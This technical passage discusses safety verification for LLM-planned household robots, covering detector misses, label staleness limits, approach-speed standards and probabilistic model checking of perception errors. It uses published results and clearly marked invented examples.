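Suppose someone tells LIMP, "Take the knife to the drawer, but avoid the person next to the fridge." LIMP marks the floor around that person as forbidden, and the path planner treats it as an obstacle. If OWL-ViT misses the person, LIMP marks no forbidden area, and the planner can send the robot straight past them even though its plan is correct for the map.

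The geometric tests can also leave people unprotected. LIMP discards any person who doesn't fit the description, so if its map places someone slightly too far from the fridge to count as "next to" it, the plan no longer has to avoid them. Discarding candidates makes sense when choosing a destination, but when the robot has to avoid someone, it is safer to leave out the description and avoid every person. LIMP also defines "in front of" relative to the origin of its map, and a user standing on the other side of the room may mean the opposite.

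The researchers tested 150 instructions in five real environments. For instructions that combined spatial descriptions with conditions about order, 79% of LIMP's plans met every constraint, compared with 38% for each of two earlier planners. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct answer) was 0.07 for the objects in the formula and 0.04 for the objects to avoid.

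The word error rates measure errors in the formula, and none of the study's five metrics scores the detector on its own, so a missed object and a mistranslated phrase can both show up as a failed plan. In the category with 79% success, 92% of the instructions had their subgoals in the right order. Grounding errors may explain part of the difference, but the results don't show how much.

### A collision after a passed check

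In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) put tighter limits on the language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which may only choose from a fixed list of tools, such as "pick" and "pour". Software rejects a call if a field is missing, a number is out of range, or the named object isn't in the scene. Before the arm moves, a motion planner checks the whole movement for collisions in a 3D model of the workspace. The system poured successfully in 29 of 40 trials on a real arm.

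Hong and colleagues report two kinds of perception error. The software can link a phrase to the wrong one of two similar containers, and it can misjudge an object's position or orientation. Most position and orientation estimates were good enough for planning, but larger errors occurred in clutter and when something partly hid the object. The check on names catches a reference to a cup that doesn't exist, but if the software confuses cup A with cup B, the call can pass because both cups exist.

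The researchers also had the arm put fruit in a bowl, and it succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the failed trial, the software miscalculated a position near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm hit something while reaching to grasp. The system sends only movements that have passed the collision check, so this one must have been collision-free in the model. Ten trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but this one shows that a movement can also pass a check and still be unsafe in a system without temporal logic.

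### Execute, clarify or reject

A robot can also respond to doubtful grounding by asking the user. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, put a gate in front of the planner. A language model compares the instruction with a summary of the map and gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- sₐ, ambiguity, such as "the chair" in a home with several
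- sₕ, hallucination, meaning that the instruction mentions something absent from the map
- s_c, conflict, such as a fridge in the bedroom when the map has it in the kitchen

The overall risk is R = 0.3sₐ + 0.4sₕ + 0.3s_c. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. Reject if sₕ > 0.80 or s_c > 0.85.
2. Ask for clarification if sₐ > 0.40.
3. Execute if R ≤ 0.30.
4. Ask for clarification if R ≤ 0.70.
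5. Otherwise reject.

The first rule keeps the average from hiding one bad score. An instruction to go to a piano that isn't on the map might score 0.9 for hallucination and 0 for the rest. R would be only 0.36, so without the first rule the robot would ask a question instead of refusing.

The researchers tested the gate on 206 instructions for a simulated flat. Every system that used a language model used GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions to execute, clarify or reject.

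| Instructions | Number | Plain LLM planner | LLM planner with map tools | Risk gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One destination | 34 | 97.1 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Several destinations | 61 | 93.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 87.8 |
| Object not on the map | 40 | 67.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| Conflict with the map | 30 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| All | 206 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |

The gate did best on ambiguity and conflict, but it beat the plain planner by only four instructions in the first category and three in the second. For objects not on the map, it scored 82.5%, the same as a simple program that picks the nearest object of the type named. The gate also made performance worse on ordinary work. With several destinations, the gated system produced the correct plan 42.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the plain planner.

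Sobczak and colleagues write that the benchmark doesn't model perception errors, so the map is always right. On a real robot, a false detection could put a nonexistent piano on the map, and the gate would have no basis for flagging it. If the detector misses a person, "drive to the table" is still consistent with the map. The gate could still help when the rule and the map use different words, by prompting the user to say whether a box cutter counts as a blade.

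### A test for the kitchen

The four naming errors suggest a procedure for testing a detector before a safety rule depends on it.

1. **List hazards by what they can do.** Things that cut include scissors, peelers, graters, box cutters and broken glass, which a search for "knife" may not find.
2. **Add the words people use for them.** Include synonyms and plurals, and ask at least two people whether each means the same thing. Store the exact prompt that the robot will use.
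3. **Add lookalikes in both directions.** A palette knife or a steel ruler may lead the detector to give a knife a harmless name, and a life-size poster may pass for a person.
4. **Photograph the same places without the hazard.** These scenes supply the count of false alarms.
5. **Run every prompt on every image with a threshold close to zero, and save the scores.** The engineer can then try any higher threshold without running the detector again.
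6. **Report each hazard and wording separately.** On Thakur and Singhal's second set of photographs, OWL-ViT's average gap between wordings was 12 points, but for kettles it was 47. Only five of the photographs showed a kettle, so the figure is uncertain, but a kitchen robot's builder would want to look into it.
7. **Treat the detector version, the prompt and the threshold as one unit.** Once the threshold, chosen on separate scenes, has passed the test, repeat the test if any of the three changes.

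### Choosing the threshold

The detection threshold should be low for objects that are dangerous to miss, such as a knife or a person, and high for objects that are dangerous to detect falsely, such as the fire extinguisher. It is therefore better to set a separate threshold for each class, as Hong and colleagues' system already does.

In this invented example, the engineer tests the prompt "knife" on 300 scenes with a knife in the gripper and 1,000 scenes with something else in it. The robot carries something past people 100 times a day, and five of those times it is a knife.

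| Threshold | Knives missed, of 300 | False alarms, of 1,000 | Missed knives a day | Needless detours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 210 | 0.05 | 20.0 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 80 | 0.15 | 7.6 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 30 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| 0.30 | 51 | 12 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 120 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.2 |

A threshold of 0.30 gives the fewest total errors, about two a day, but nearly one a day is a miss in which the robot carries a knife up to somebody. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 prevents one such miss every ten days and adds about 12 detours a day, or 124 detours for each miss prevented. If a detour takes ten seconds, preventing a miss takes about 20 minutes of the robot's time, which seems worthwhile.

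Even then the robot misses a knife every 20 days, and a lower threshold may not solve this. In Thakur and Singhal's test, the best detector failed to find about 6% of the labelled objects with the threshold at 0.001. The engineer needs other evidence, or a different proposition. Let harmless(held) be true only if the software has positively identified the object in the gripper as something safe. The rule becomes

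□(¬holding(something) ∨ harmless(held) ∨ ¬near(person))

An object that the detector doesn't recognise now counts as dangerous. The remaining dangerous error is a false positive for harmless(held), such as a knife labelled "spatula". The software can make this error rarer by requiring a high score for "spatula" and a low one for "knife". The object that scored 0.31 and 0.27 would fail both tests, and the robot would keep it away from people.

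## Limiting how old the scene graph may be

Even if a detector labels a person correctly and puts them in the right place in the scene graph, near(person) can have the wrong value ten seconds later because the kitchen has changed. A better prompt or threshold can't prevent this, since the label was correct when the software stored it.

### How a correct label becomes false

In the simplest case, somebody walks in. Near(person) becomes true, but the graph still lists it as false. This is a false negative, the dangerous error for the knife rule.

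An object can also move. If somebody takes the fire extinguisher to the garage, its node stays beside the stove, and the robot turns on the stove with no extinguisher within reach. If a guest goes home but their node stays at the table, the robot takes an unnecessary but harmless detour around the empty chair when it carries a knife.

*A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas et al., 2026) distinguishes motion that a robot can perceive directly from motion that it can only infer from the result, such as a chair in a new place. A person's motion can be either kind, depending on whether they walk past the camera or come in behind the robot.

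### Four delays

A label's age is the time between when its camera image was taken and when the rule depends on the label. Four delays contribute to this age. The times in the table are invented.

| Delay | What happens | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera takes an image and the detector processes it | 0.2 s |
| Map update | The software matches the detections to nodes and stores them | 0.2 s |
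| Planning | The language model writes a plan from the graph and the checker approves it | 5 s |
| Execution | The robot carries out the plan up to the step that depends on the label | 12 s |

When the robot reaches the drawer with the knife, the predicted label for near(person) is based on an image 17.4 seconds old. A label reported during the drive is only 0.4 seconds old if the camera has the person in view.

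Published systems give an idea of the first two delays. *Learning to Evolve* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that updates its 3D model of an office 22 times a second. It takes 1.6 seconds to locate a requested object and about 6.2 seconds to reconstruct an object's surface in detail before handling it. The update rate doesn't determine the delay, because software can deliver 22 updates a second with each one half a second old.

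Engineers should use the slowest response time, because a person can walk in during a slow response. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) notes that safety standards require worst-case execution times in such calculations. The software should also timestamp each node with the time the image was captured, since the time the node was stored would leave out the sensing delay.

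### The age limit

Suppose the camera last saw a person τ seconds ago. Their recorded position is d metres from where the robot is now, the record may be wrong by up to ε metres, and they walk at no more than v metres a second. At the time of the image, they were at least d − ε from the robot's present position. Since then they can have come at most vτ closer. The software may therefore conclude ¬near(person) only if

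d − ε − vτ > 1.5 m

With v = 1.6 m/s and a perfectly accurate position (ε = 0), the person must have been this far away:

| Age of the sighting | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 2.1 m |
| 1 s | 3.1 m |
| 2 s | 4.7 m |
| 10 s | 17.5 m |
| 17.4 s | 29.3 m |

Solving for τ gives the maximum age, (d − ε − 1.5)/v. If the person was 5 m away when seen and the position error is at most 0.2 m, the maximum age is about two seconds.

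When a checker approves a plan in advance, d is the distance from the recorded person to the robot's planned position at each step. Few kitchens are 29 m long, so the last row of the table rules out any conclusion about the drawer. The approval depends on the person staying at the table. The person may well stay there, but the formula doesn't show it, so the robot needs a newer sighting during the drive.

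### The approach speed in ISO 13855

The value of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, an international standard for placing light curtains and other safeguards around machines. Its third edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, that edition calculates the distance between safeguard and hazard as

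S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the approach speed and T is the response time of the whole system, so K × T corresponds to vτ. The last two terms are additional allowances. K is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arm movements, although designers may use 1.6 m/s for both at distances above half a metre.

People can move faster than the standard's walking speed. ISO (2010) states that the previous edition does not cover running, jumping or falling. In a home with children, an engineer might set v to 3 m/s, and a two-second-old sighting would then need 7.5 m instead of 4.7 m.

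### The distance closed while the robot stops

The age limit describes the present moment. If the robot finds that somebody is coming closer, it still needs time to react and brake, and the distance shrinks meanwhile. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* (2023) gives a formula for this that counts both the robot's movement and the person's. Added to the age limit, these terms give

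d − ε − vτ − (v_r + v)t_r − (v_r/2 + v)t_s > 1.5 m

where v_r is the robot's speed, t_r its reaction time and t_s its braking time. The robot's speed is halved in the last term because a robot that brakes evenly covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed.

Suppose the kitchen robot drives at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes in 0.5 seconds. The gap between it and the person shrinks by 0.63 m during the reaction and 0.93 m during braking, about 1.6 m in all. If the last sighting is two seconds old, the required separation is now 6.3 m. If "near" includes an outstretched hand, the engineer must add the length of a person's reach. The knife counts as part of the robot. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* (2022) likewise includes the tool in the space that a stopping robot may sweep through.

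Stopping in time still doesn't satisfy the knife rule, which forbids holding a knife near a person whether or not the robot is moving. Somebody can walk up to a stationary robot and break the rule for it. Putting the knife down would help, but if that takes six seconds, a person can cover 9.6 m first. The engineer can either accept that people may cause violations or weaken the rule:

□(holding(knife) ∧ moving → ¬near(person))

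A robot that stops in time can keep this rule, although a person can still bump into the blade.

### People the robot has never seen

The software needs a distance and a time to apply the age limit, and it has neither for a person who has never been in the graph. If it applies the limit to every person node and there are none, it tests nothing, and the closed-world assumption makes near(person) false.

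The solution is to also record when the robot last saw each part of the floor empty. Suppose that τ seconds ago the robot could see all the floor within r metres of its present position, and nobody was there. Anyone who has entered that circle since then has moved at most vτ metres into it, where v is a person's maximum speed, so nobody can be within 1.5 m of the robot if r − vτ > 1.5 m.

The proposition area_clear was true if the robot had found nobody within 1.5 m during the last second. That radius is too small, because a person standing 2 m away during the observation could be right beside the robot a second later. If the observation is one second old, the radius must be more than 3.1 m.

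Walls and doors often limit the view. If the robot sees the whole kitchen and the open door is 3.5 m away, somebody may be standing just outside, out of sight. The robot can then rely on its view for (3.5 − 1.5)/1.6 = 1.25 seconds.

### Furniture and tools

A top speed is a poor model for a chair. Somebody could carry it out of the room in ten seconds, so a worst-case limit would make the record useless almost immediately, yet most chairs stay put for hours. A rate of change per hour describes them better. If an object moves λ times an hour on average, and moves are independent, the probability that it has stayed in place for t hours is

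e^(−λt)

The chance of a move reaches 1% after about 0.01/λ hours. The rates below are invented.

| Object | Moves | Age at which a move is 1% likely | Chance of a move in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 1 a year | 3.7 days | 0.02% |
| Fire extinguisher | 2 a year | 1.8 days | 0.05% |
| Bread knife | 3 a day | 4.8 minutes | 22% |
| Chair | 5 a day | 2.9 minutes | 34% |

The result is a probability, unlike the limit for people, which is guaranteed as long as nobody exceeds the assumed speed. An engineer could use a rate for people too, but the limit would then depend on their habits.

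A persistence filter combines such a model with what the robot sees. Suppose the extinguisher has a 90% chance of still being in its place. The robot looks, and the detector, which misses 10% of extinguishers and reports 10% of absent ones as present, finds nothing. The new probability is

0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

One failed look therefore leaves an even chance, and a successful look would have raised the probability to 99%.

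### Predicting where an object has gone

Objects don't move at a constant rate. A mug may travel from cupboard to table to sink and back every day. In *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) built PredictiveGraphs to learn such routines. Each edge between an object and a place where the robot has seen it has one model of how long the object stays and another of how long it takes to return. A schedule, either learned or estimated by a language model, determines which of the two models gets more weight. Recent observations count heavily at first, but in the navigation tests their influence fades almost completely after 30 minutes, and the predictions then depend mainly on the schedule.

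The researchers tested the system in a three-room laboratory with 21 objects and 28 places to put them. For three weeks they moved the objects by hand according to a schedule and scanned the rooms every two hours during the day. They asked the robot to find objects at times up to a week after the last map update. The robot had two attempts per query and succeeded if it ended within a metre of the object with the object in view, or if it gave up when the object was absent. In one example, 146 hours after the update, it found a hairbrush in another room and took a detour around a closed door.

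| System | Not moved (40 queries) | Moved (40) | Absent (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictiveGraphs | 70% | 65% | 75% | 69% |
| HOMER, a neural network that predicts moves | 45% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| DualMap, which updates its map but doesn't predict | 62.5% | 35% | 35% | 46% |
| ConceptGraphs, a static scene graph | 77.5% | 0% | 50% | 41% |

The static graph never found an object that had moved. It did slightly better than PredictiveGraphs on objects that had stayed in place, so prediction may hurt performance when nothing has changed.

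These results measure how well the robot finds objects, but a safety rule would need separate rates for false absences and false presences. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues compared perfect image segmentation with ordinary perception in 250 simulated queries. False absences, in which the robot wrongly gave an object up as missing, rose from 2.4% of all queries with perfect segmentation to 9.6% with ordinary perception. This is the dangerous error if the object is a knife that the robot should keep away from a child. False presences, in which the robot wrongly expected to find an object, stayed at 0.8% of all queries, or two queries. But only 18 objects were absent, so the error rate for absent objects was 11%, which is the relevant rate for the fire extinguisher.

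### Correcting the map on arrival

Jiang and colleagues' system, Multi-modal Interactive Fields, corrects its scene graph when new observations contradict it. While the robot walks, the system compares the objects it sees with those in the stored graph and calculates a score from differences in position, appearance and relations. If the score exceeds 0.45, the robot scans the area again, revises that part of the graph and makes a new plan.

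At that threshold, the software detected 95.1% of real changes and raised a false alarm in 4.2% of cases where nothing had changed. A threshold of 0.25 would have detected 99.2% of changes but raised the false alarm rate to 18.7%. The researchers chose 0.45 because it had the best F1 score, but a safety rule may need a lower threshold.

Researchers changed the scene in an office of about 100 m² after the first mapping, then sent the robot to the affected objects. The robot succeeded if it reached the object in a suitable pose or correctly reported that the object was gone.

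| System | Moved | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOV-SG, a static scene graph | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| ConceptGraphs with rescanning | 38% | 35% | 12% |
| Khronos, which tracks changes over time | about 18% | 61% | about 12% |
| Multi-modal Interactive Fields, no map revision | 64% | 68% | 42% |
| Multi-modal Interactive Fields, full system | 94% | 98% | 86% |

The second row is weak evidence about the value of rescanning, because the test didn't let any system rescan the whole office between the change and the task. The increase from 64% to 94% for moved objects is better evidence that revising the map helps, since the same robot produced both figures.

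This test, too, measures finding and reaching objects. The researchers report a 0% collision rate in separate trials, which compared ways of modelling an object's surface before the robot handles it. Those trials don't concern people or show whether an outdated map leads to collisions. The system deliberately leaves moving people out of its stored map, and the robot steers around them as temporary obstacles. This is sensible for navigation, but a checker that looked up near(person) in that map would not find any moving people.

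### Looking before the turn

*Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring safety. The robot has one camera on its base and another on its arm. For each object, the software stores a probability that the map is still right about it. If the robot doesn't see the object for a long time, the software adds artificial evidence of a change, which makes the record less certain without deleting it.

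Empty floor also expires. For each patch of floor away from known objects, the software keeps two numbers, α for observations that it was occupied and β for observations that it was free. Without a new observation, both drift back towards their starting values:

α ← (1 − ρ)α + ρα₀, β ← (1 − ρ)β + ρβ₀

Here ρ is a small number that sets the speed of forgetting. If α and β start at 1 and observations raise β to 19, the estimated chance that the patch is occupied is α/(α + β) = 5%. If the robot never looks again, this estimate gradually rises to 50%, which amounts to "unknown".

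The arm camera then points at places where the map is uncertain and the robot is about to drive. The researchers compared this with four other ways of aiming the camera, using three loops in each of three cluttered rooms.

| Arm camera | Loops completed without collision |
|---|---|
| Aimed at uncertain areas near the path | 9 of 9 |
| Aimed at the path 8 seconds ahead | 6 of 9 |
| Aimed at uncertain areas anywhere | 3 of 9 |
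| Fixed forwards | 3 of 9 |
| Aimed at random | 3 of 9 |

Pointing the camera at the most uncertain parts of the map did no better than keeping it still. Using uncertainty to direct the camera helped only when combined with the planned path. This supports rechecking a label at the steps where the plan depends on it, rather than keeping the whole map up to date.

But the collisions were with walls and furniture, and nothing in these rooms moved between loops. Qian and colleagues also demonstrated their method in changed scenes, but did not compare it with another method there. In a simulation, the camera turned towards boxes that had shifted since the previous loop. The researchers had switched off the gradual loss of confidence, so the simulation did not test how well expiry works. In a real office, the robot changed its route on four visits as the researchers moved a large shelf back and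 forth.

### Rescan, look again or let the record expire

Periodic rescanning is the simplest policy. Just before a new scan finishes, a record can be as old as the interval between scans plus the time a scan takes. Scanning the house daily is enough to keep the chance of having moved below 1% for both the sofa and the extinguisher. The robot would have to scan every five minutes to do the same for the bread knife, and no schedule is fast enough for people.

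Looking again before a risky action suits things that move often. The four-step kitchen plan depends on near(person) only while the robot holds the knife, so that is when it should look for people. With the door 3.5 m away, the robot needs a new view at least every 1.25 seconds during its six-second drive, which in practice means keeping a camera on the door. An arm camera is awkward for this because turning it would also swing the knife, so the kitchen robot needs a second camera on its base or head.

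The third policy is to change a value to "unknown" when its age passes the limit. This prevents a missed scan or a blocked view from leaving an old value in use, though it doesn't make the map any newer. The robot's runtime monitor then determines how the robot should act on "unknown". For people, the limit depends on how far the robot is from where the person was last seen, so the software has to recalculate it as the robot drives.

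Expiry must not delete the node, because under the closed-world assumption, deleting a person's node makes near(person) false and removes any rule written for that person. *DynamicGSG* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes an object only when more than half of it should be in the camera's view and the image no longer matches. This prevents the software from deleting objects merely because the robot hasn't looked at them, although someone standing in front of an object might also spoil the match.

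A clear view of an empty chair shows only that the person has left it. They may still be in the kitchen, so their node should stay in the graph with its position marked "unknown". If the last sighting of the person behind the fridge door was 12 seconds old when the robot reached the drawer, establishing ¬near(person) would have required a distance of 20.7 m, so the label at that step would have been "unknown" instead of "false".

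## Calculating the chance that a plan breaks its rule

Someone deciding whether the robot may carry knives at home needs to know how often it will end up beside a person while carrying one. Miss rates and age limits describe only the labels, and the same miss rate can lead to many violations or very few, depending on how often the robot looks and what it does after each look. Calculating the risk therefore requires a model of the controller, the software that chooses the robot's next movement, as well as the detector's error rates.

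### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix records how often a detector reports each label for each true label. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses such a matrix to calculate the probability that an LTL formula holds. Let C(y, x) be the probability that the detector reports y when the true label is x.

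1. Fix the truth x, such as "a pedestrian is waiting".
2. For each state s of the vehicle and each possible report y, find the state s′ that the controller moves to when it receives y.
3. Add up the probabilities of all reports that lead from s to s′: Pr(s → s′) = Σ C(y, x).
4. Give the resulting table of probabilities to a model checker, together with the formula.

The table defines a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Programs such as Storm and PRISM calculate the probability that a run of the chain satisfies the formula. The controller acts on the reported label, but "pedestrian" in the formula means a real pedestrian, so the result is the probability that the true trace satisfies the rule, σ ⊨ φ.

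Badithela and colleagues use the example of a car on a road of 65 cells. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting beside cell 57, and must not stop if nobody is waiting. Its speed, in cells per step, can change by one at each step. When a pedestrian is waiting, the detector reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "other object" with probability 2/15 and "nothing" with probability 3/15. The controller slows the car to a speed of 1 if the detector reports "other object" and accelerates if it reports "nothing".

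A car that starts in cell 1 at a speed of 10 has to slow down at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells takes it exactly to cell 56. For the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "other object" will do, since both make the car brake. At the last step only "pedestrian" brings it to a halt. The probability of stopping in time is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

(The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.) A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so it needs only one correct report at the right moment. The same detector gives that report with probability 10/15, or 67%.

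Mistaking the pedestrian for an object can cause a violation only at the last step. The confusion matrix counts all such mistakes equally, so identifying the ones that cause a violation requires the model of the controller. Tuning the detector to miss fewer pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for them, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there, which the rules also forbid.

### Counting decisions instead of people

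A confusion matrix normally counts objects. If five pedestrians are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds only one, the matrix records four misses, although the car stops for one pedestrian just as it would for five. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore builds the matrix over propositions that the controller acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian in this distance band". It also uses a separate matrix for every 10 m of distance, because detectors miss more at some distances than at others.

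In front-camera images from 85 driving scenes, YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, found only 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 m of the car (20%). At least one pedestrian was that close in 101 images, and the detector reported a pedestrian within 10 m in 27 of them (27%). The 27% figure is closer to what the car's rule depends on. Using separate matrices for each distance roughly doubled the calculated probability of obeying the rules at low speeds.

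Even so, the probability of following the rule was only about 20% with a top speed of 1. Badithela and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single camera, a detector trained on other photographs, and the lack of tracking between images. With randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 100% once the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

The right proposition depends on what the robot does with the answer. If the kitchen robot puts the knife down whenever it sees anyone, "somebody is near" is enough. If it steers around each person it detects, detecting only one of two people may send it towards the other, so the engineer needs a separate proposition for each side of the route.

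### Three chances to see a person

The kitchen robot is carrying the knife towards a person standing still on its route. It checks for people at distances of 4 m, 3 m and 2 m, and turns away if it detects the person at any of them. If it misses the person all three times, it comes within 1.5 m and breaks the rule. The miss rates in this example are invented.

| Look | Miss rate | Probability that the robot is still approaching |
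|---|---|---|
| at 4 m | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| at 3 m | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| at 2 m | 0.05 | 0.004 |

This model is a small Markov chain, and multiplying the miss rates assumes that the misses are independent. Under that assumption, three mediocre looks seem to produce a fairly good result of four violations per 1,000 approaches.

Now suppose that in 2% of scenes the person is crouching, half hidden by a cupboard door, and the detector misses them with probability 0.7 at every distance.

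| | Standing | Crouching |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Probability of three misses | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.004 | 0.7³ = 0.343 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0039 | 0.0069 |

The total chance of a violation is about 0.011, or 11 violations per 1,000 approaches. Nearly two thirds of these violations occur in the crouching scenes, which make up only one in fifty scenes.

An engineer who had only average miss rates would not find this out. Averaged over all scenes, the three rates are 0.406, 0.21 and 0.063, hardly different from the rates for standing people. Their product is 0.0054, half the true figure. The errors are correlated across looks: a miss at 4 m makes it more likely that the person is crouching, and so more likely that the next look will fail too. For two looks with miss rates m₁ and m₂ that vary from scene to scene, the exact relation is

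E[m₁m₂] = E[m₁]E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

where E is the average over scenes. The covariance is positive when the same scenes are hard for both looks, and multiplying the averages leaves it out.

Using the average rates can also lead the engineer to choose the wrong fix. The next table gives violations per 1,000 approaches, calculated first from the average rates and then from separate rates for standing and crouching people.

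| Change | From average rates | Scenes kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Halve the miss rates for standing people | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Halve the miss rate for crouching people | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Add a fourth look, as good as the third | 0.3 | 5.0 |

Based on the average rates, improving the detector for standing people would prevent five in six violations, and improving it for crouching people would be almost pointless. When each scene is calculated separately, improving detection of standing people removes about a third of the violations, while improving detection of crouching people removes more than half.

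Treating the scenes separately still assumes that the three looks within a scene are independent, but a door that hides the person from one position may hide them from all three. Without any assumption about how the misses are related, the engineer can say only that the chance of three misses is at most 6.3%, the chance of a miss at the last look. The most direct remedy is to test whole approaches and count those in which every look fails, because that number can't be calculated from separate photographs, however many there are.

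### Bright and dark taxiways

The same problem appears in data from an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and network with confusion matrices from 11,108 images, then built a PRISM model to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

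Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent and representative samples and that conditions don't change afterwards. Small counts are another problem. TaxiNet assigned none of the 2,101 images in one heading class to a particular wrong class, so the model gives that error a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule for tests without a miss, its rate could be as high as 0.14%. They therefore also experimented with confidence intervals for the final probability, based on the number of images behind each entry.

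Their model includes a safeguard that rejects doubtful images and reads the camera again. In the test data, 82.1% of images passed, and the model gives every new reading the same chance of passing, so the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.6%. But if the light is poor, an image taken a moment later will probably fail too, and the aircraft will abort more often than the model predicts.

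Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the same images into bright and dark ones in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They used a separate matrix for each group to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps. Each probability is the worst case for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

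| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of straying |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model treats the lighting at each step as independent of the step before, so it can switch between bright and dark at any step. Its estimate of 30.7% is ten times too high for a sunny afternoon and far too low for a dark evening.

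Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. Suppose that each scenario, such as 20 bright steps, has an error probability of at most ε from any starting distribution that meets a certain requirement, and that the runs without an error end in a distribution that meets it too. Then k scenarios in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1% and 100 scenarios, the bound is 63%, so an ε that looks small may still be too large for a robot that works all day. The rule covers only conditions for which somebody has collected images.

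### Choosing a controller to suit the detector

These calculations take the controller as given. An engineer can also have a program search for a controller that works well despite the detector's errors. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, DeepDECS. It combines verification of the neural network with the synthesis of Markov models to produce controllers that Calinescu and colleagues describe as correct by construction.

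In the kitchen, such a program might make the robot approach more slowly so that it gets a fourth look. But if the program used average miss rates, it would calculate 0.3 violations per 1,000 approaches when the true figure is 5.0. A search for the best controller tends to favour controllers that score well because of errors in the model. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) adapts the method to changing surroundings by monitoring the perception network over a window of recent inputs, so that the robot can switch to a new controller.

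### Perception contracts

An engineer can also start from the controller and work out how large a perception error it can tolerate. This bound is called a perception contract. The engineer then proves that the robot is safe as long as errors stay within the bound, and tests whether they do.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the formal version. Perception is a function h that turns the true state x and the environment e into a report. R is a set of states that the robot should never leave. A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable reports, and it has two parts:

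- h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every e in a stated range of environments.
- If the robot starts in R and every report is in M(x), the controller keeps it in R.

The engineer tests the first part and proves the second. According to the paper, researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

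In the kitchen, suppose the robot drives at 0.5 m/s towards a person who stands still. It measures the distance ten times a second and starts to stop when the reported distance is 2.3 m or less. It can cover 0.05 m between measurements and needs another 0.275 m to react and brake. If perception overestimates the distance by at most e metres, the robot stops more than

2.3 − e − 0.05 − 0.275 = 1.975 − e

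metres from the person. This is at least 1.5 m if e is at most 0.475 m, so the contract is "the reported distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 47 cm". Underestimates need no limit, because they only make the robot stop early.

A contract suits measurements better than detections, because a detector that misses the person reports no distance to compare with the true one. For the three looks, the engineer could write a contract that allows misses at 4 m and 3 m but requires a detection at 2 m. The proof is then easy, but perception breaks the contract in 6.3% of approaches. The robot can't break its rule more often than that, however the misses are related, which is an advantage over multiplying rates. In most of the approaches where the contract is broken, though, the robot would have seen the person earlier and turned away, and the contract gives no way to count these cases.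 Watson and colleagues object more generally that contracts "cannot quantify system safety if the contracts are not met".

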